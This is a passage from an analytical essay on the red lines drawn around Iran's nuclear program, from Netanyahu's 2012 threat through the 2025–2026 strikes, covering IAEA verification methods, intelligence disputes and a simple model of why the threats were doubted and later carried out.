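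The line also left a gap that Iran could exploit. Converting the gas to oxide preserved most of the enrichment work, and technicians can turn the oxide back into gas fairly quickly. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that analyzes IAEA data, later calculated that Iran's reconvertible 20% material was equivalent to about 300 kilograms of gas, more than the limit. The institute still considered the oxide an improvement, because reconversion would take time and inspectors might notice it.

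Iran gave up the rest of the gas through negotiation. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, it diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms that it held the following January, in return for limited relief from sanctions. It finished by July 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*. Israel's threat had coincided with Iran holding the stock just below the amount needed for a bomb.

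### The American line at a weapon

Barack Obama refused to adopt Netanyahu's red line. His own was an Iranian nuclear weapon. *Obama's Dangerous 'Red Line' on Iran*, an opinion article in The Nation that opposed Obama's line, described the evidence he would look for: a rush to enrich the stockpile to weapons grade, the expulsion of inspectors, or an open or secret push for a bomb. The article did not list a large stock of 20% enriched uranium.

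Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement between Netanyahu and Obama to whether having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb amounts to having one. Netanyahu's position treats the two as practically equivalent, while Obama's assumes that Iran would still have to build the device, which would give the United States some time to respond. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticizes the whole search for a measurable limit. He argues that policymakers prefer tangible indicators because they can count them, although a government's intentions for its program matter most.

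Having a weapon is the least arbitrary limit, since everyone understands the difference between having one and not having one, but it lets a country collect everything else it needs. For years this hardly mattered. Brewer and Miller (2021) point out in *A Redline for Iran?* that every American president since Bush had kept "all options" open to prevent an Iranian weapon, and that none had needed to specify what would trigger an attack while Iran was many months or even years from having the material for a bomb. By December 2021 they put breakout time at perhaps a month. President Joe Biden had promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch," and his envoy, Robert Malley, had warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran came "too close for comfort." Neither statement specified how close Iran could come before the United States would act.

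By then Iran was well past the line Netanyahu drew in 2012. He had wanted to stop Iran before it came within a few months or weeks of having enough material for a bomb, and its breakout time was one month.

### The 2015 caps and their collapse

The 2015 nuclear deal replaced a single threatened limit with a set of negotiated ones. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the resulting gas, and do no enrichment at Fordow. For ten years, it could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, all at Natanz. The negotiators chose these limits together to make Iran's breakout time about a year. The other parties could bring back UN sanctions if Iran broke the terms, and military force remained possible but was not the main threat.

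The 3.67% enrichment limit was arbitrary, as any number would have been, but inspectors could check it, and the other caps closed the obvious ways around it. Iran kept to the limits on enrichment, but twice in 2016 it slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and then shipped the surplus abroad.

Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal in May 2018 before breaking the caps. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and then enriched uranium to 4.5%, just above the permitted level. That November it restarted enrichment at Fordow. It returned to 20% in January 2021 and went to 60% in April, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for the explosion. Iranian officials described the steps as reversible and offered to undo them if the United States lifted its sanctions again.

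Donald Trump's administration had meanwhile tried to hold Iran to the limits of a deal that the United States no longer observed. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, a 2019 article by Brewer and Nephew, says the administration treated any reduction in the one-year breakout time as unacceptable. In May 2019 the national security adviser, John Bolton, described any expansion of enrichment as a deliberate attempt to shorten that time. Brewer and Nephew noted that the red line had previously been a weapon, or the ability to make one quickly, and that the administration had moved it to any departure from the deal. They added that nobody knew whether it would enforce the new line. Iran crossed that line within weeks, and the United States responded with more sanctions.

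Iran's steps were small, much like those Altman describes. Moving from 3.67% to 4.5% enrichment does not produce a bomb, and Iran came close to one only by accumulating such moves. The steps differ from a land grab in that Iran took them openly and announced most of them in advance. It wanted its opponents to notice and offer it concessions to stop.

### Sixty percent, and traces near 84%

Iran kept its enrichment level at 60%, far above every cap it had accepted, for four years. In January 2023 it produced very small amounts of uranium enriched to near 84%, which inspectors detected at Fordow. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* suggests that the way operators had connected their IR-6 centrifuges probably contributed. Both accounts are compatible with an accident, and Iran did not then accumulate material at that level.

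Britain, France and Germany drew a line just above it later that year. According to Foreign Affairs (2024), they threatened to restore UN sanctions if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade or sent missiles to Russia. Iran is not known to have produced weapons-grade uranium. In September 2024 the three governments accused it of sending the missiles, but they responded with measures against Iranian aviation instead of restoring the UN sanctions.

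In 2023 the United States instead reached an informal understanding with Iran. Iran slowed its accumulation of uranium enriched to 60% and halted attacks by allied militias on American forces, while Washington paused some of its pressure on Iranian oil exports. The understanding broke down after the war in Gaza began that October. In November, right after a meeting of the IAEA's board ended without a formal censure, Iran sped up production again and returned to the centrifuge configuration that had probably led to the 84% traces. The United States did not immediately resume its pressure on oil exports, although Iran had abandoned both of its main concessions.

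In early 2024 Iran reduced its stock of 60% uranium for the first time. It diluted 31.8 kilograms, and the stock fell by 6.8 kilograms over the quarter to 121.5 kilograms, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's uranium enriched to 60% shrinks but problems persist* (2024). The difference between the amount diluted and the fall in the stock implies that Iran also made about 25 kilograms of new 60% uranium that quarter. The IAEA reported no reason for the dilution.

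Brewer, who interviewed American, European and Middle Eastern officials, lists several possible reasons why Iran diluted some of its 60% uranium. Western governments had warned Iran privately that the growing stock seriously concerned them. On 2 February, American aircraft struck 85 targets connected with Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias in Iraq and Syria, after a militia killed three American soldiers. The IAEA's board was also due to meet in March, and Iran may have wanted to avoid a censure. The private warnings may well have mattered, but the concession was small. By the IAEA's rule, about 42 kilograms of 60% uranium contain enough uranium-235 for one bomb. Iran had diluted less than 42 kilograms and still held nearly three times that amount, so its breakout time did not change.

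The restraint did not last. The stock rose from 121.5 kilograms to 440.9 kilograms by June 2025. It grew by about half in the three months before the IAEA's May 2025 report.

By the summer of 2024 Iran was also testing the American red line against building a nuclear weapon. The US director of national intelligence reported in July that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position" it to produce a device if it chose to. In *Blocking the Breakout*, Noronha (2024), a fellow at JINSA, describes a private American warning about computer modeling relevant to weapons. Such modeling falls short of building a bomb, but it shortens the work that remains. Noronha wanted the United States to declare a firm line against breakout but not define it too exactly, because an exact definition would show Iran how far it could safely go. Altman and Miller's theory implies the opposite danger, that Iran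 would exploit a vague line to go further. Iran had by then profited from both problems.

### The demand for no enrichment

In April 2025 Witkoff suggested on television that Iran might be allowed to keep enriching to 3.67%, but he reversed himself the next day. By May he was describing "one very, very clear red line" and saying, "We cannot allow even 1% of an enrichment capability." Parsi (2025), in *Witkoff’s latest ‘zero enrichment’ red line has zero chance of working*, predicted that Iran would see a trap and that the opportunity for a deal would pass.

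Witkoff's demand revived the one Bush had made when Iran was only starting to enrich. Iran had now been enriching for nineteen years, so it had already crossed Witkoff's line when he drew it. It could comply only by dismantling a program it regarded as its right under the Nonproliferation Treaty, so the demand was compellence from the start. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides had still not settled whether Iran could enrich at all when the attack came.

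No new crossing of a red line triggered the June 2025 attack. Iran had not enriched uranium to 90% or expelled the inspectors, and American intelligence agencies still believed that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, which defends the American decision to join the attack, cites Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium, its rejection of an American proposal, the passing of a negotiating deadline, and Iran's weak air defenses, which made the moment unusually favorable. These may be good reasons for a strike, but Iran could not have learned them from any previously declared limit on its program.

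The second war changed the terms again. In talks in Pakistan in April 2026, American negotiators proposed a 20-year pause rather than a permanent ban, according to The Hill's *US proposed 20-year pause on Iran’s nuclear program in Pakistan talks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* reported that the two main obstacles to an agreement were the length of the pause and the fate of the 60% uranium. Araghchi complained of "shifting goalposts." Trump said on 16 April that Iran had agreed to hand over its "nuclear dust," apparently meaning the uranium. If Iran ever agreed to that, it no longer does. On 11 November 2026, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had again ruled out sending the uranium to another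 country as part of a deal with the United States.

### What made Iran stop where it stopped

Technical limits explain some of the early restraint. In 2012 Iran could not have produced a bomb quickly even if its leaders had wanted one. By 2021, Iran was stopping at 60% enrichment because its leaders chose to, not because of technical limits. The step from 60% to 90% takes about 1% of the total separative work, and the traces near 84% show that Iran's machines could go well beyond 60%.

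Sanctions alone do not explain much of Iran's restraint either. Netanyahu conceded in his 2012 speech that they had hurt Iran's economy without stopping its nuclear program, and Iran made its largest advances after the United States restored them in 2018. Offers to ease sanctions worked better. Iran received some relief when it removed its stock of 20% enriched uranium gas in 2014, accepted caps on its program in 2015 and slowed its production of highly enriched uranium in 2023. Those steps went further than anything it did in response to a threat alone. Threats may have helped bring Iran to those negotiations, as Pauly argues, but they did not keep it to the terms after the United States withdrew the relief.

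Iran's conversion of enriched uranium to oxide in 2013 is better evidence that the threats worked. It intensified as the stock neared the limit, produced fuel that Iran did not need, and started long before anyone offered relief in exchange. Iran stayed within the limit Netanyahu had drawn, but it gave up little by doing so, because the oxide preserved most of the enrichment work and the centrifuges kept running. It gave up even less when it diluted uranium in 2024.

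It is harder to tell why Iran respected the American line, which was drawn at a weapon. Brewer describes Iran as a hedger, a state that deliberately builds the option to make a bomb without making one. A hedger wants to stop just short of that line, so Iran would have behaved in much the same way whether it feared an attack or had its own reasons to wait, such as disagreement among its leaders. The two explanations also overlap. Brewer attributes the halt of 2003 to international pressure and the risk of attack, so fear probably helped to make hedging attractive.

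Iran's behavior at limits it had a strong reason to cross is a better test. After 2018 it wanted leverage over the United States, and higher enrichment provided some. It went to 4.5%, 20% and 60% despite American warnings. Threats seem to have restrained Iran when complying required little sacrifice or when it already had doubts about going further, but not when it had to give up something it wanted.

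Better-designed lines might not have changed this. Altman and Miller caution that a state may cross a weak line for reasons other than its weakness. The 2015 caps were precise, verifiable by inspectors, and hard to get around. Iran kept to them for more than three years, then abandoned them because it was no longer getting the sanctions relief it had accepted them to obtain.

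## What inspectors and intelligence services could see

Netanyahu drew his 2012 red line at enrichment because Israel could watch centrifuge plants but might never find a workshop where Iran was building a detonator. This reasoning held up in June 2025, when the IAEA could report Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram while American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether Iran was moving toward a weapon. After the bombing began, the agency lost track of the uranium as well.

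### How inspectors measure uranium

Inspectors start from Iran's own books. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran must tell the agency what nuclear material it holds, where and in what form, and must report every change, such as filling a cylinder with gas or feeding it into a cascade. The inspectors then work much like auditors in a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they find. The agency calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

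MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

If a store opens with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 30 and sends out 20, inspectors should find 110. If they measure 109.8, 0.2 kilograms is unaccounted for. A small gap is normal because no measurement is exact. At an enrichment plant the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2%, which is less than a kilogram on Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium. A bomb takes about 42 kilograms of that material, so Iran could not have hidden the removal of that much within the measurement error.

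To measure the closing stock, inspectors weigh each cylinder and subtract the weight of the empty container. This gives the amount of gas but not its enrichment. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so inspectors can estimate the enrichment by holding a detector against the cylinder. For a precise figure, they send a small sample of the gas to the agency's laboratory near Vienna, where a mass spectrometer separates the atoms by weight.

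Inspectors cannot repeat all this at every visit, so they close a measured cylinder with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact, the old measurement still holds. Cameras monitor whole rooms by taking photographs at intervals between visits. Together, seals and cameras give the agency an unbroken record from one measurement to the next, which it calls continuity of knowledge. If the record breaks, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

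These methods all check what Iran has declared, while swipe samples can reveal nuclear work it has not declared. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium, which settle as dust. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory picks out single particles and measures the enrichment of each. The results indicate the level of enrichment reached there, but not the amount of uranium produced.

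Iran must also give the agency design information, meaning drawings and descriptions of each plant, which inspectors check by walking through it. They learn which pipes connect which cascades and where to put their instruments. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, inspectors noticed that operators had connected two cascades differently from the declared arrangement. They took swipe samples the next day, and within weeks the laboratory had found the traces of uranium enriched to near 84%. Inspectors could not tell from the design check and the samples whether Iran had made the material on purpose.

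The agency's standard practice is to verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A month is roughly the time a country would need to turn such uranium into bomb components, but it is too long an interval for a country that could enrich a bomb's worth of 60% uranium to weapons grade in a few days. In practice inspectors came more often. They were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, two days before the attack.

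### The loss of access

Iran took these methods away over several years, starting with the ones that reached beyond its declared uranium.

| Method | How soon it gives a result | When the agency lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to places outside declared nuclear sites | About a day after the request | February 2021 |
| Early notice of new plants | When Iran decides to build | February 2021 |
| Cameras in centrifuge workshops | When inspectors collect the recordings | Recordings in February 2021, cameras in June 2022 |
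| Enrichment monitor on the pipes | Continuously | June 2022 |
| Accounting reports | A month or two | June 2025 |
| Weighing and gamma readings | The same day | June 2025 |
| Laboratory samples of gas | Weeks | June 2025 |
| Swipe samples | Weeks to months | June 2025 |
| Seals on cylinders | At the next visit | June 2025 |
| Commercial satellite images | Days | Still in use |

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places where a country has declared no nuclear material. It also stopped following a newer rule that requires a country to report a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule requires the design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency says the newer rule still binds Iran.

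For more than a year the IAEA's cameras kept running in Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings. When the agency's board censured Iran in June 2022, Iran had the cameras removed, along with the other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal. Grossi told the board in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and would not be able to restore it. Iran's declared plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges in June 2025. Nobody outside Iran knows how many more it had made, and a few hundred would be enough for a small secret plant.

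In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's inspectors, who Grossi said made up about a third of the most experienced people assigned there. Governments may reject individual inspectors. The agency still had 122 approved for Iran two years later, so visits continued, but without some of the people most likely to notice details such as a misplaced pipe.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed and 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) traces the case back to 2002. The latest investigation began in 2019, the year after Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The archive helped inspectors find sites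 that Iran had never declared. Swipe samples from those sites contained uranium particles, and Iran gave no credible explanation for them.

The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material." This finding concerned undeclared material and activities, most of them dating from the weapons project that Iran halted in 2003. It is consistent with an estimate of the 60% stock to a tenth of a kilogram, because Iran had declared that uranium and inspectors were still measuring it. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

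### 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, based on Iran's declarations, inspectors' checks up to the day before and the past performance of the plants. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency extrapolated the remaining 8 kilograms, which equalled about a week's growth, as the stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms since mid-May.

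At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's yardstick is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

So the stock was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (Murphy, 2026) gives the same figure. The worked example of the 60-to-90% step came to nine because it accounted for the uranium-235 that ends up in the waste, which the yardstick leaves out. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, which contained enough uranium-235 for one more bomb.

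Iran, its enemies and its friends on the board all had the same figure from the same source, which was unusually good for deterrence. If Israel or the United States had drawn a clear red line at a specific quantity of uranium enriched to 60%, everyone would have known within weeks whether Iran had crossed it.

### Weaponization

Inspectors had no comparable information on weaponization. Safeguards track nuclear material, and a physicist who simulates an explosion on a computer uses none, so inspectors have nothing to measure or sample. To cover this gap, the 2015 deal banned some of this work, including computer models of nuclear explosive devices, but the agency has been unable to check that ban since February 2021. Foreign governments had to rely on intercepted messages, informants and stolen documents.

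*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* recounts that until mid-2024, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a nuclear device it could test. They then stopped saying so. During 2024, American and Israeli officials told reporters that Iranian scientists were doing work on computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives that could help them build a weapon. Modeling can predict how the explosives will compress the weapon's uranium core, and metallurgy is needed to make the core. Both have other uses, and the officials disagreed about what the modeling was for. One American official said that most of the Iranian government did not know about the research.

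Brewer concludes that Iran was quietly advancing its weaponization work to get closer to a bomb while trying to calm tensions with its enemies. That is plausible and fits his view of Iran as a hedger. The work could also have been a group of scientists preparing for an order that might never come, and even good intelligence about the research would not necessarily show which explanation was right.

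Satellites occasionally help. In October 2024 Israel bombed Taleghan 2, a building where Iran had once done explosives work for its weapons project. A year later the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite imagery shows possible high explosives containment vessel at Taleghan 2* described new construction there around a large cylindrical object. A containment vessel would let scientists set off explosives indoors. The institute called the object only a "possible" containment vessel because the imagery cannot show what Iran intends to do inside.

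By 2025 the American and Israeli services had reached different conclusions. In March Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the project he suspended in 2003. The Israeli military said on 13 June that Iran had a secret plan to develop every part of a weapon and had made "concrete progress" on components. In May, Austria's intelligence service had called the weapons work "well advanced."

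Levitt (2025), a counterterrorism specialist at the Washington Institute, argues in *Why War?* that the US and Israeli governments had the same information but interpreted it differently. They agreed about enrichment, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could probably make enough material for one bomb in less than a week. They disagreed about how much it mattered that Khamenei had not authorized a weapon, and about whether the defeats of Iran's allied militias had made its leaders decide to hurry. Israel believed they had, and gave Trump its assessment in February 2025.

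Outsiders cannot check whether the two services saw all the same evidence. But American officials also disagreed among themselves. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told senators in closed session on 17 June that the missing order meant little. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards, and mocked the idea that it did not intend to score. A few days later, after Trump had told reporters that Gabbard was wrong, she said Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks." Her new statement was about capability and her earlier one was about a decision, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

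The United States drew its red line at a weapon, so enforcing it meant judging whether Iran's supreme leader had decided to build one or soon would. Analysts with excellent sources disagreed about this. Iran could let inspectors weigh its uranium, but it had no way to prove that its scientists had stopped short of designing a weapon.

### What the bombing did to the view

Inspectors stopped work on 13 June 2025 and left Iran by the end of the month. On the first day of the attack, Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials." Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material to another location. On 2 July Pezeshkian signed the law that suspended cooperation.

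The two sides came close once to restoring inspections at all declared sites, when Grossi and Araghchi agreed on procedures for them in Cairo on 9 September. On 20 November the board asked for a full account of the uranium, including its locations, quantities and chemical forms, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. The agency stopped its inspections again after the second war began in February 2026. It has since returned only to the power reactor at Bushehr, which was not suspected of holding the missing uranium.

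The agency's knowledge of the 60% uranium therefore dates from June 2025. Soon after the strikes, Grossi said that Iran might have moved canisters of it to a secret place beforehand, while Trump insisted that it was too heavy and dangerous to move (Michigan Public, 2025). A satellite had photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June, four days before the attack. By April 2026, Grossi thought that a large share of the uranium had been at Isfahan when the war broke out and had stayed there (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Grossi*). He called this "our best estimate" because nobody had been able to check the seals. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) pointed out that the agency could no longer report the stock's chemical composition either, which is a serious gap because uranium metal would be a step closer to a bomb than uranium gas.

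Satellite images show activity around the tunnels but not its purpose. In January, *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) reported that vehicle traffic had increased and appeared related to reburying two of the three entrances. Soil over an entrance protects what is inside from a bombing or a commando raid. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran that it had also seen regular vehicle activity there, and asked to count the uranium. Iran answered that the complex had suffered an illegal attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran three weeks later.

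The agency was most worried about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had been due to visit on the morning Israel attacked. Iran had written only the day before that it "intends to establish" the plant. In February 2026 the agency offered, without success, to look at the design drawings in Tehran if Iran would not let it into the site.

In his 13 November 2026 report to the board, Grossi wrote that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was and was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let inspectors see it or its design. Reuters reported that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, though a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. Grossi again cited the vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran may be moving its uranium to the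 plant.

Grossi also wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. He proposed "incremental steps" toward inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

The United States and its European partners say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran answers that the United States, as a member of the board, would learn whatever the inspectors found and might use it to choose new targets. Iran also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, as Reuters reported on 19 November. The argument is convenient for a government that has uranium to hide, and Iran had been cutting back access since 2021, long before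 anyone bombed its enrichment plants. Its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections. But the worry has some basis, because the most useful thing an inspector could now establish is which tunnel the uranium is in, and that would also help an air force choose a target.

The strikes meant to keep Iran from a bomb also destroyed much of the means of telling how close it was to one. Iran had already restricted the agency's monitoring, but the agency could still account for the uranium until the morning of the attack. Restoring that count would be slow. Inspectors could confirm most of the old figures within days if they returned and found every seal intact, but if Iran claimed that some cylinders lay crushed under rubble, they might never be able to verify it. One bomb requires less than a tenth of the stock, so even a fairly small unexplained loss could include enough uranium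 for a weapon.

### Whether intelligence can make up the loss

Defenders of the strikes reply that Israel and the United States never depended on inspectors alone. Israel knew Iran's nuclear scientists well enough to target at least 14 of them when the war began. Its agents had also found the nuclear archive, which inspectors had not. Commercial satellites have since detected rebuilding at Taleghan 2. In September, Iran International's *Construction surges at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reported that they had also detected a burst of construction at a deeply buried complex near Natanz. Somebody would probably notice if Iran tried to dig its uranium out of the Isfahan tunnels.

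Intelligence services are better than inspectors at finding people, plans and secret buildings, which matter more for weaponization than for enrichment. They are worse at measuring quantities of nuclear material. After the June 2025 strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with low confidence that they had set the program back by months, while Trump announced its total destruction and the CIA soon gave a much more favorable assessment of the strikes' effect. Nobody could send an inspector to settle the disagreement. Secret evidence also persuades fewer people. Russia and China could dispute an Israeli report more easily than a weight recorded by the IAEA, and Iran cannot use Israeli intelligence to demonstrate that it is complying.

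Watching the tunnel entrances is a reasonable precaution if Iran has to bring the uranium out to enrich it. Iran would not have to if the enrichment plant that inspectors never reached is inside the same complex and has working centrifuges. Iran's IR-6 cascades at Fordow had up to 174 machines each. If each machine delivers about five units of separative work a year, a common outside estimate, one such cascade could turn 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about four weeks. The plant may be empty or ruined. Iran had described it only as something it intended to establish, and the strikes wrecked tunnel entrances and ventilation at Isfahan, according to an assessment reported by Iran International. A visit on 13 June 2025 would probably have shown whether the plant held any centrifuges.

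## Why the threats were doubted, then carried out

Israeli and American leaders threatened to attack Iran's nuclear sites for about twenty years before they did so, and for most of that time Iran had reason to doubt the threats. By June 2025, Iran's leaders expected an attack if nuclear talks with the United States failed. But the first bombs fell two days before the next round of talks and caught senior commanders at home.

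Two simple conditions, one for each side, help explain why the threats were doubted and then carried out. In both, governments weigh gains against losses, which real leaders do only roughly, and all the numbers are invented.

### When a program stops and when a strike pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to push its program past a declared line. Let q be the chance that its rival strikes if it crosses, and r the chance that the rival strikes even if it does not. A strike costs the government L, and crossing without being struck gains it G. On average, crossing is worth (1 − q) × G − q × L, and stopping is worth −r × L. The government does better to stop if

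(q − r) × L > (1 − q) × G

Suppose G = 10, L = 20 and q = 0.6. If r is 0, the left side is 12 and the right side is 4, so the program stops. If r is 0.45, the left side is only 3 and the program continues, even though the rival is just as likely to punish a crossing and the punishment would be just as severe. If q and r are equal, the left side is zero, and a heavier punishment makes no difference.

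A target may also refuse because it values crossing the red line highly. With r at 0 and G at 40, the comparison is 12 against 16, and the target continues its program even though stopping would make it perfectly safe. So a refusal alone does not show that the target distrusted the offer.

The threatener faces a different calculation. It gains from a strike if

chance of success × value of the delay > cost of the strike

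A strike's harms to the attacker include retaliation, lost aircraft and trouble with allies. Suppose a strike has an even chance of success, and the delay is worth 20 if the program has crossed the line and 12 if it has not. Before subtracting those harms, the expected gain is 10 if the program has crossed the line and 6 if it has not.

| Cost of a strike | Program past the line (gain 10) | Program short of the line (gain 6) |
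|---|---|---|
| 15 | No strike | No strike |
| 8 | Strike | No strike |
| 5 | Strike | Strike |

If a strike costs the threatener 15, it will not carry out its threat against a program that has crossed the line. If the cost falls to 8, it will, even though neither the program nor the threatener's aims have changed. At 5, it gains by striking even a rival that has complied. The rival has a good reason to stop at the line only when the cost is 8, because at 15 it can cross safely and at 5 stopping does not protect it. A promise not to attack can restore that protection, but only if the threatener would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain by attacking.

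### Why the threats went unexecuted

For years a strike looked dangerous and unlikely to succeed. American officials worried that Israeli bombing would damage the program without destroying it, because Iran had buried and dispersed so much of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Iran might then continue the program in secret. It might also attack American bases, Arab allies and oil shipments in the Persian Gulf, drawing the United States into the war. Israel also feared retaliation by Hamas, Hezbollah and the Syrian government on its borders.

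Eisenstadt thinks that American leaders exaggerated these dangers and that they weakened their own threats by sending mixed messages. Each time they reassured a public tired of Middle Eastern wars, they also gave Iran a reason to test their limits.

Fordow made success especially unlikely for Israel, which had nothing like the American massive ordnance penetrator. The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025) explains that the bomb weighs 30,000 pounds and that only the American B-2 bomber can deliver it without being detected by Iranian radar. Israel could start a war alone, but it could not finish destroying the nuclear program, which was meant to be the reason for the war.

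Obama's administration used this capability to threaten Iran. Pauly quotes Jake Sullivan, then an adviser to the vice president, as saying that aircraft were deployed conspicuously "so that Iran could see that we could pursue a military strike". The one-year breakout time behind the 2015 caps also relied on this capability, because American planners thought a year would be long enough to detect a secret weapons effort and destroy it.

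The United States also used its superior weapons as an argument for Israel to hold back. Ilan Goldenberg, who tracked tensions between Israel and Iran for the Pentagon under Obama, calls this a "hug-and-punch strategy" in Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). American officials told Israel that the United States could strike far more effectively and would do so if necessary, and that Israel should not. Iran therefore faced an Israel that wanted to strike, but only the United States could reach Fordow, and it preferred not to strike.

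The restraint continued in 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly for the first time. In April President Biden told Netanyahu that the United States would not join a counterattack on Iran. In October he said publicly that he did not support a strike on nuclear sites, and Israel did not hit the enrichment plants when it attacked that month.

By the end of that year, attacking Iran had become much less dangerous for Israel, because Israel had crippled Hezbollah and much of Iran's air defense. Reuven Hazan, an Israeli political scientist, told Michigan Public that Israelis had come to realize an operation against Iran "can be done with little damage to us". Netanyahu had wanted to attack for decades, so the reduced danger explains the timing of the war better than any change in Israeli aims. Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% may also have led Israel to place more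 value on delaying the nuclear program.

Even though striking Iran had become less risky, Israel still needed American help with defense and logistics. It planned a strike for May 2025 that was meant to delay an Iranian weapon by at least a year. Trump refused to help and chose to negotiate, according to the National Iranian American Council's *Trump “waved off” Israeli strikes on Iran*, which summarizes a New York Times report. The council (NIAC) favors diplomacy with Iran. JTA's *Trump scuttled Israeli attack on Iran’s nuclear facilities* recounts that the refusal disappointed observers who had thought the moment was ideal for a strike when Trump took office.

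American policy changed in June. Within hours of Israel's first attack, Trump called it "excellent", and by 17 June, The New York Times found, he had largely decided to bomb Fordow. Israel's success had reduced the risk to the United States, whose aircraft later met no enemy fire. The one remaining task was to destroy Fordow, which only American bombers could do. The Arms Control Association suspects that Netanyahu planned it this way, since he announced that he would eliminate Iran's nuclear program while lacking the means to destroy Fordow. Domestic politics also mattered. Trump watched admiring coverage on Fox News and asked an ally how the strikes were "playing".

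Leaders act on the losses they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. After a twelve-day war with no American deaths, they had reason to expect few losses in the next one, but the war of 2026 brought heavier losses.

### Five rounds and an unclear deadline

Trump opened the diplomacy of 2025 with a letter to Khamenei proposing a nuclear deal. He revealed the letter on 7 March, and it reportedly allowed two months to reach an agreement. In early April he said that Israel would lead an attack if Iran did not fully dismantle its program, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

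The two sides met in Muscat on 12 April, in Rome on 19 April, in Muscat again on 26 April and 11 May, and in Rome on 23 May. Omani diplomats carried many of the messages between them. The five rounds lasted a little over fifteen hours, according to the times given in The Iran Primer, an online reference on Iranian affairs. Negotiators of the 2015 deal had needed twenty months to get from an interim agreement to a final one.

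Both sides reported progress, but the American demands grew. Before the first round, Witkoff said the American red line was weaponization, but he soon moved it to enrichment. On 2 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran must also give up long-range missiles and its support for allied militias. On 8 May, Witkoff added that Iran must dismantle its enrichment plants and send its enriched uranium abroad.

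It was also unclear when the deadline fell. Two months from Trump's letter ended in early May, between the third and fourth rounds of talks, and nothing happened. At the round on 26 April, American negotiators again tried to impose a sixty-day limit, which would have ended on 25 June if counted from that day. On 13 June, with Israeli aircraft over Iran, Trump wrote that he had given Iran sixty days and that "Today is day 61", according to L'Orient Today's *Trump urges Iran to continue negotiations*. That count starts in mid-April, about when the talks began.

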